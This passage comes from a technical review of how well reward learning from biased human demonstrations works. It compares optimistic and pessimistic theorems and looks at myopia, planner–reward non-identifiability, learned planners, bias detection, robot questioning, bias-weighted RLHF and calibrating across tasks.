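Another theorem in the 2024 paper concerns arbitrary small changes in behaviour. A model is robust to them exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce behaviours that are far apart, and no continuous model meets this condition. The proof relies on people who are almost indifferent. With an inverse temperature of 2, a person picks an option 50.5% of the time if it is better by 0.01 and 49.5% of the time if it is worse by 0.01, so opposite preferences produce behaviour that differs by only one percentage point. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in their longer treatment that such weak preferences may be rare. The stakes are also small in absolute terms, but a STARC distance rescales the rewards and so treats the difference as a complete reversal.

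### Where the two groups differ

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the reward | Distance between parameters | Difference in how rewards rank policies |
| Rewards the learner considers | Set by a few parameters; one in the experiments | Every reward function, unless someone restricts them |
| Several rewards fit equally well | Excluded by assumption | Central to the results on discounting and beliefs |
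| Standard for success | Small error on average, for the true reward | Small error for every possible reward |

Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 greatly changes its parameters without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite order. They add that several rewards fit the data equally well in most real tasks. They also find strong log-concavity hard to interpret, and note that Hong and colleagues leave open whether to expect it in typical cases. Hong and colleagues accept much of this and list better measures of reward similarity and the problem of multiple fits as future work.

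Most of the gap comes from assuming a single best fit. The two walkers with $x=20$ and $x=-20$ fit the same behaviour equally well, so Theorem 3 does not apply to them. Better models of people would not remove this part of the problem, because even a learner that knew the bias exactly could not tell the walkers apart.

The pessimistic theorems have a matching weakness, because a single contrived pair of rewards is enough to prove them. Restricting the class of rewards can rule out such pairs. For example, if only one transition in the task carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, but point out that the restricted class must still contain the person's true reward.

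Whether designers can describe human preferences with a few well-chosen parameters is still disputed. If they can, the relevant theorem is the one that keeps the error in the inferred reward proportionate to the error about behaviour. If they need a flexible reward, such as a large neural network, offsetting rewards become possible and the guarantees no longer hold.

A robust learner might seem to escape the dilemma by keeping the whole feasible reward set. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends an earlier result of this kind to groups of agents. For every reward $r$ in the true set there is an $\hat r$ in the estimated set with

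$$|r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)|\;\le\;\zeta\,\mathbb 1\{\pi(a|s)=0,\ \hat\pi(a|s)>0\}+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big|V(s')\big(P(s'|s,a)-\hat P(s'|s,a)\big)\big| .$$

The second term is proportional to the error in the transition probabilities. The first appears when the estimated policy includes an action that the real one never takes, and $\zeta$ is how much worse such an action is under $r$. The set as a whole therefore changes gradually as the error in beliefs grows, even when no single reward in it can be trusted. But a set that is almost right can still contain both walkers' rewards, and then it can't be used to decide whether to take the detour.

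### The same bias at longer delays

Even with one parameter and no offsetting rewards, sensitivity depends heavily on the horizon. If a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95 when the person's is 0.90, it infers a reward $t$ steps away to be $(0.90/0.95)^t$ times its true value. This factor is 0.76 at 5 steps and 0.067 at 50.

In the next table, the true $\theta$ is still 2 and the learner sees unlimited choices at only one delay. The last column is the error in $\theta$ divided by the gap between the person's behaviour and the unbiased counterpart's.

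| Delay in steps | Gap in behaviour | Inferred $\theta$ | Error in $\theta$ per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 points | 1.89 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 16.0 points | 1.53 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 24.4 points | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 18.2 points | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 3.4 points | 0.13 | 0.55 |

At a delay of 50 steps, the person behaves almost as they would without the bias, because a reward of two units that far away is not worth waiting for at either discount factor. Yet the inferred reward is 0.13, which is too small by a factor of 15. This error does no harm at that delay, but an assistant that used the same estimate for a choice at five steps would turn down an option worth 1.548 in favour of one worth 1.

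Theorem 3 holds at both delays, but its constant changes. For $\theta$ between 0 and 2.5, the learner's $c$ falls from 0.25 at five steps to 0.0025 at fifty, so $2/c$ rises from about 8 to about 800. At fifty steps, the divergence is only 0.0047 nats, but the error is 1.87, close to the theorem's upper bound of 1.95. A linear relationship with a steep enough slope can therefore behave much like the pessimists' case.

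The slope also determines what a floor can achieve. At 50 steps, a floor of 3.4 percentage points is enough to cover the unbiased counterpart, compared with 16.0 points at five steps. But the 3.4-point floor leaves every $\theta$ from −2.3 to 2 in the feasible set, so the learner cannot tell whether the person likes the later outcome. A floor in percentage points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the delay at which the learner observed the choices.

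### A wrong guess about randomness

Some errors in the behavioural model are much more forgiving. In an appendix on misspecified experts, Villin and colleagues consider a demonstrator whose inverse temperature is $\eta_P$ when the learner assumes $\eta_L$. Behaviour in their setting depends only on the inverse temperature times the reward, so the demonstrator looks like someone with the assumed temperature whose rewards are all $\eta_P/\eta_L$ times as large. The resulting loss satisfies

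$$\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}\;\le\;\Big(\frac{\eta_P}{\eta_L}-1\Big)^{2}\;\max_{P}\,\|\theta\|^2_{\mathcal H_P(\theta)} ,$$

where $P$ ranges over the environments and $\mathcal H_P$ measures how strongly behaviour there responds to changes in the reward. Doubling the mismatch quadruples the loss. The square arises because the learner compares the demonstrator with the best policy for the assumed temperature, and near an optimum a small step costs almost nothing.

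The two-option example behaves this way. Suppose the person has the correct discount factor of 0.95 but a higher inverse temperature than the learner assumes. The loss, measured as Villin and colleagues do, with a bonus for randomness, is about 0.0005 units per choice if the inverse temperature is 10% higher and about 0.002 if it is 20% higher. This agrees with Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong temperature does no damage, since it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Errors about myopia do more damage because myopia shrinks distant rewards more than near ones, which no single rescaling can reproduce.

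The general guarantee again has a demanding condition. The true reward and the one that explains the behaviour must be at most $1/\big(\eta_L B_\phi H(H+1)\big)$ apart, where $H$ is the number of steps and $B_\phi$ limits the size of the features that describe each step. In the paper's experiments, $\eta_L=20$, $H=100$ and $B_\phi=1$, so this limit is 1/202,000. For a reward vector of length 1 that the data can fully identify, the guarantee therefore covers a temperature mismatch of up to about 0.0005%. The two-option example suggests that the quadratic pattern extends well beyond that, but the theorem does not prove it.

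### An experiment to tell the cases apart

Neither group has shown which case describes real people. Skalse and Abate ran no experiments, and the human test by Hong and colleagues had one unknown parameter and one pooled policy. In a decisive experiment, researchers would pay participants for outcomes, so that the reward is known, and have each person make choices at delays from one step to fifty or more. The payments would have to be large enough to outweigh boredom and effort, which people also care about. The researchers would also create false beliefs of known size, for example by letting some participants practise on a version of the task with slightly different odds.

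The researchers would then fit the same Boltzmann model to each person separately, once with a reward that has a single free parameter and once with a reward that can differ for every state and action. The score would be how much the person loses when an assistant acts on the inferred reward in tasks the learner has not seen.

If the optimists are right, this loss should fall towards zero as the divergence between the person and the model does, at a similar rate for short and long delays and for both kinds of reward. If the pessimists are right, participants who behave almost identically should have very different losses, and the spread should widen with longer delays and more reward parameters. For the one-parameter reward, the experiment would also measure the slope a designer needs to translate a floor on behaviour into a limit on the reward.

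## Whether the size and direction of bias can be measured

A designer needs to know the size of the bias to set a floor, and at least its direction to build a bias-shaped set. The running example assumes that the person discounts at 0.90 and would discount at 0.95 without the bias, which gives both. With real people, the designer has to estimate these values, and the demonstrations are the obvious source.

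### Every reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that demonstrations alone cannot determine the size or direction of a person's bias. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They assume the learner knows $\pi$ perfectly, so there is no sampling error.

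They prove in Theorem 1 that for every policy $\pi$ and reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R)=\pi$. The proof uses the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward. Observing the policy therefore rules out no reward function. Watching the person in more environments need not help, because an unrestricted planner can produce any behavior in each one. Whatever the learner then does on the person's behalf, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

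The person who waits 59.0% of the time shows what this means for a floor. Every row below produces exactly that behaviour.

| Planner | Value of the later reward | How often the person would wait without the bias | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.95, no bias | 1.526 | 59.0% | 0 |
| Myopic, discount factor 0.90 | 2 | 74.9% | 16.0 points |
| Too patient, discount factor 0.99 | 1.24 | 48.0% | 10.9 points |
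| Perverse: favours the worse option | −1.526 (and −1 for the immediate unit) | 41.0% | 17.9 points |
| Habit: waits 59.0% of the time whatever the rewards | Anything | Anything | Up to 59.0 points |

The data fit every gap from zero to 59.0 points, and a bias in either direction.

### Why simplicity does not choose the right pair

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. They then construct three absurd pairs that fit any policy $\pi$:

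- a planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

These three pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. A short program can take the simplest compatible pair and apply its planner to its reward to get $\pi$, and a few more instructions turn $\pi$ into any of the three. This assumes a programming language that can express these steps briefly, as ordinary ones can. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back also takes only a few symbols, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

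Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the correct pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. The correct pair would have to specify the strength of each bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes.

A designer who estimates the floor from the simplest explanation of the demonstrations could therefore get almost any answer. The greedy pair treats the person as perfectly rational, which makes the floor zero, while the anti-greedy pair treats every action as the worst available. As with myopia, validation on more of the same behaviour cannot show which pair is correct. Kim and colleagues also face this problem when the true values of their declared bounds are unknown, in which case they treat the bounds as tuning parameters.

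Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" and conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation cannot provide. Several groups have proposed such assumptions or gathered other kinds of evidence. To guarantee coverage, a robust learner needs an upper bound on the bias, not just an accurate estimate. If the estimate is too low as often as it is too high, a floor of that size fails to cover the unbiased counterpart half the time.

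### Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards

If the learner knows a person's goals in some tasks, it can learn how they go wrong there and apply that to other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated people in 14-by-14 grids in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained a neural network to imitate the simulated person's planner on 7,000 grids with known rewards. They then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the person's behaviour on 1,000 other grids.

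A second version of the method did not use known rewards and instead assumed that the person was close to optimal. The researchers therefore first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together. Both versions assume that the person plans the same way in every grid.

The score is the reward an optimal planner earns using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The averages cover 12 simulated people, including myopic planners, overconfident planners and hyperbolic discounters, with and without random noise.

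| Learner | All 12 | Noisy naive hyperbolic discounter | Myopic, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal person | 67.0 | 52.8 | 82.8 |
| Assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7 | 77.3 | 77.0 |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 98.5 | 81.0 |
| Learns both, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 75.8 | 82.6 |
| Learns both, with no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Learning the planner helped on average, but the network did much worse than an exact planner. When the person was optimal, a learner using an exact planner scored 98.1, while the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9. For the myopic person in the last column, an exact planner that wrongly assumed the person was optimal scored 87.5, higher than every learner in the table.

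The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, the learner that did not start near optimal predicted an optimal person's actions 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the learner that did. The rewards the first learner inferred were nevertheless almost worthless.

This method estimates the person's bias but gives no limit on how large it could be, because the network settles on one planner. It also assumes that a person uses the same planner in every task. Shah and colleagues consider this assumption very strong, because people probably use different rules of thumb in different tasks. The method needs thousands of complete policies for tasks with known rewards, which no real person will provide. In later simulations by Chan and colleagues, even a rough model of the right bias often helped, which suggests that a designer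 could learn a few parameters of a known bias from far fewer tasks.

### Forcing failures to expose a bias

A learner can also change what the person experiences and watch the response. Biechy and colleagues study someone who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail at unknown rates, while the learner sees only the choices. The person updates their beliefs correctly from what they perceive, but a bias may distort that perception.

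One kind of bias is static: the person registers a success as a success with probability $u$ and a failure as a success with probability $v$. An option with a true success rate of $\mu$ then seems to succeed at the rate

$$\nu=u\mu+v(1-\mu).$$

The biased person behaves exactly as an unbiased person would if the true success rates were $\nu$. With $u=0.75$ and $v=0.15$, for example, true rates of 20%, 50% and 60% look like 27%, 45% and 51%. Several classifiers, given up to 800 choices, did no better than chance at telling the two people apart. They also failed when $u$ was 0.30 and $v$ was 0.80, a bias that completely reverses the person's choices by making the best option look like the worst.

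Confirmation bias is easier to expose because it depends on what the person already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, someone who expects an option to succeed with probability $m$ notices a failure with probability at most $C(1-m)^p$, where $p > 1$, so more confident people notice fewer failures. The learner therefore tests for the bias by making a favoured option fail repeatedly. A biased person keeps choosing the option after an unbiased person would have given up on it.

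In simulations, the learner could identify the biased person with 95% accuracy after 16 rounds if it also forced the choice of option, and after 27 if it let the person choose. The proven upper limit for the forced-choice version was 260 rounds. Unbiased people suffered an average of 16.1 forced failures in that version and 9.6 when they could choose.

The simulated bias was extreme. At the start of the main test, a biased person noticed about 3 in 10,000 failures of the favoured option. When they noticed about 8% of failures, the learner needed 18 rounds to reach the target with forced choices and 34 with free choices. When they noticed about 11%, the learner with free choices did not reach the target within 600 rounds.

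The test also cannot detect a static bias with $v=0$, where the person never mistakes a failure for a success. It would miss myopia for a similar reason, since a myopic person who sees an option fail repeatedly gives up on it, as an unbiased person would. Because the learner only decides between two fully specified types of person, a positive result shows that a bias exists but does not limit its size. Biechy and colleagues did not test people, and they warn that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real use. They also want a strict ban on fabricating outcomes.

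### Asking about what the person neglected

Sometimes the learner can simply ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider people who teach a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. While concentrating on keeping the mug upright, a teacher may forget to keep it away from a laptop. The probability of a demonstrated path $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

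where $\phi_i$ measures a feature of the path such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects behaviour, so the demonstrations cannot distinguish indifference from inattention. This is a small version of the planner-reward problem.

The robot identifies features that vary widely across the demonstrations, reports its uncertainty about them, and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. It then relies mostly on the new demonstrations for the neglected features and on the original ones for everything else.

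Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The quality of the robot's paths, measured as a share of the range from worst to best, rose by 0.021 when the robot explained what it was unsure about. It fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when the robot showed what it had learned before asking.

Most of that benefit came from the weighting. Without it, the score in the explanation condition fell by 0.017. When the researchers applied the same weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The explanation does justify the weighting, because it gives reason to believe that the person attended to the named feature. But the explanation always named the right feature, so the study did not test what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong.

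A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with questions about which of two paths the person prefers. The learner discards what the demonstrations implied about the neglected features and starts again from a flat prior. In simulations, this raised the score by an average of 13.0% after five questions. In a study with 12 people, both the new prior and the explanations improved the result after ten questions, though the researchers again gave the system the correct list of neglected features.

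Starting again is useful for a robust learner because it requires no upper bound on the bias. The learner only has to identify which part of the evidence is unreliable. This works for lapses that attention can correct, but a myopic person who concentrates on the delay will still give a myopic answer, and someone with a false belief will still answer according to it. The researchers in the robot studies also told participants what the goals were, whereas outside the laboratory some features vary because the person doesn't care about them.

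### Spotting biased answers one at a time

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. It usually assumes one inverse temperature for every choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary it from choice to choice. Another language model acts as a judge and gives each chosen answer a score $D$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to reflect a cognitive bias. The inverse temperature is then

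$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-k(c-D)\big)},$$

where $c$ is a threshold and $k$ controls how abruptly $\beta$ falls as $D$ passes it. Choices that look biased have less influence on the learned reward.

The judges gave the higher bias score to the more biased of two answers in 98.0% of pairs on one dataset and 82.2% on another. The researchers had built every pair to contain one biased answer and one correct or less biased one, so these figures do not show how often a judge would recognise a bias in an ordinary choice, where both answers or neither might be biased. The 82.2% also relied on 20 labelled examples of each type of bias, which the researchers used to reverse the scores where the judge was systematically wrong.

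The annotators were simulated too. In the main tests, Horter and colleagues labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger dataset, a model trained with the varying temperature answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 2% after training with a fixed temperature. The gain over a fixed temperature exceeded 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but was at most one point for the four types on which the judge's accuracy was below 55%.

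A model trained on the smaller dataset correctly answered 44.3% of the larger dataset's questions about anchoring, a modest improvement on the untrained model's 37.7%.

The score $D$ is a probability that a bias is present, so it puts no limit on the size of the bias. In the two-option example, suppose a judge correctly flags the immediate unit as the myopic choice, and the learner gives each such choice a weight below 1. A weight of 0.48 recovers the true $\theta$ of 2, but the learner infers 1.67 with a weight of 0.8 and 2.42 with a weight of 0.25. To pick the right weight, the designer would already have to know how myopic the person is.

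### Borrowing or measuring a discount factor

Economists can measure myopia more directly. They offer people a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, then calculate the discount factor that their choices imply. Because people differ widely, a designer using such a study needs the low end of the distribution rather than the average. Suppose the average is 0.90 per step and most people fall between 0.85 and 0.94. A floor based on the average is 0.160, but covering someone at 0.85 takes 0.305. The study's margin of error can't be used to find the low end, because it measures only the uncertainty in the average.

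Even one person's discount factor can change with the question. People who prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, but reverse that preference when both payments are a month later, have a daily discount factor below 0.909 in the first choice and above it in the second. Applying the first factor to long delays gives absurd results, since even at 0.909 a day, a million dollars in a year would be worth less than a billionth of a dollar today.

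Measuring the person's own discount factor over delays like those in the task works better. In the two-option example, the myopic person chooses the later reward 59.0% of the time at five steps and 35.3% at ten. If the learner knows how noisy the choices are, these frequencies imply that $\gamma^5\theta=1.181$ and $\gamma^{10}\theta=0.697$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\gamma^5=\frac{0.697}{1.181}=0.590,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma=0.90\ \text{ and }\ \theta=2 .$$

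A 95% interval for $\gamma$ runs from about 0.84 to 0.96 after 100 choices at each delay, and from 0.894 to 0.906 after 10,000. The lower end is an upper bound on the person's myopia if their discount factor is constant and the reward is worth the same at both delays.

Discounting at 0.90 is not necessarily a mistake. The person might discount at 0.95 and believe that every step carries a 5.3% chance of losing the reward, which would produce the same choices at every delay. If that belief is false, the unbiased counterpart is the same as for myopia. If it is true, or if the person cares less about the future, there is no bias to correct. Choosing 0.95 as the standard is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say no data can supply.

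False beliefs are harder to carry over to a new task. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) analyses AI systems, but its mathematics applies to anyone who acts on an internal model of causes and effects. In the paper's example, a system chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts how each affects its current patients. New patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models make the same predictions for all the current patients but different ones for the new patients. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%, while under the other the figures are 80% and 40%.

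An observer cannot tell which treatment the system will choose in a new setting, even if the observer knows the system's goal and knows that it chooses optimally by its own model. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for ruling out a choice, which is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the old setting. A designer who has measured someone's false beliefs in one task therefore has little basis for bounding that person's bias in another, unless the tasks overlap.

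### Calibrating on twenty tasks

A designer can avoid modelling the bias by measuring its effect on behaviour directly. Suppose the designer pays someone for outcomes in twenty tasks, so the reward is known, and records the same number of choices in each. The designer can then calculate how often the person would wait if they had correct beliefs, a discount factor of 0.95 and no bias. The gap for each task is the distance between this frequency and the observed one. The designer uses the largest of the twenty gaps as the radius of the ambiguity set for the next task, where the reward is unknown.

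The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 21 gaps is equally likely. This holds, for example, if the designer draws all 21 tasks at random from the same pool. Each gap is then equally likely to be the largest, so the next one exceeds the previous twenty with probability at most $1/21$. The ball covers the unbiased counterpart with probability at least

$$\frac{20}{21}\approx 95.2\% .$$

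The designer does not have to add a statistical radius, because the gaps already include the sampling error in the observed frequencies. Guo's calibrated radius is similar, but it covers the distribution that generated the data.

The twenty tasks can also show the direction of the bias. Suppose the person waited too rarely in all of them, by 2 to 16 percentage points. By the same argument, the gap in the next task lies between the smallest and largest of these gaps with probability at least $19/21$, or 90.5%. If it does, and the person waits 59.0% of the time in the five-step choice, the unbiased frequency lies between 61% and 75%, and $\theta$ between 1.58 and 2.00. Waiting is better throughout this range, whereas a symmetric ball with a radius of 16 points does not determine whether waiting is better.

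These probabilities are averages over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of the twenty tasks. A particular set of twenty may contain only easy tasks. The next table assumes that the designer draws tasks independently from the same pool and that no two gaps are equal.

| Statement about the largest of twenty gaps | Probability |
|---|---|
| The next task's gap is no larger | 95% |
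| None of the next ten gaps is larger | 67% |
| None of the next twenty gaps is larger | 50% |
| At least 90% of all tasks in the pool have a gap no larger | 88% |

The designer would need 59 tasks instead of 20 to be 95% confident that the radius covers at least 95% of the tasks in the pool. Even then, the gap could be arbitrarily large in the tasks the radius doesn't cover.

Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet, because designers usually know the reward only in small, short, paid tasks, while people want help with savings or health. In the two-option example, the gap grows from 16.0 points at a delay of five steps to 24.4 at ten. If all the calibration tasks have delays of up to five steps, a radius based on the person's long-run behaviour is at most 16.0 points, which is too small at ten steps however many tasks the designer uses. The calibration tasks need delays as long as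 those the assistant will face, which for retirement savings would mean an experiment lasting decades.
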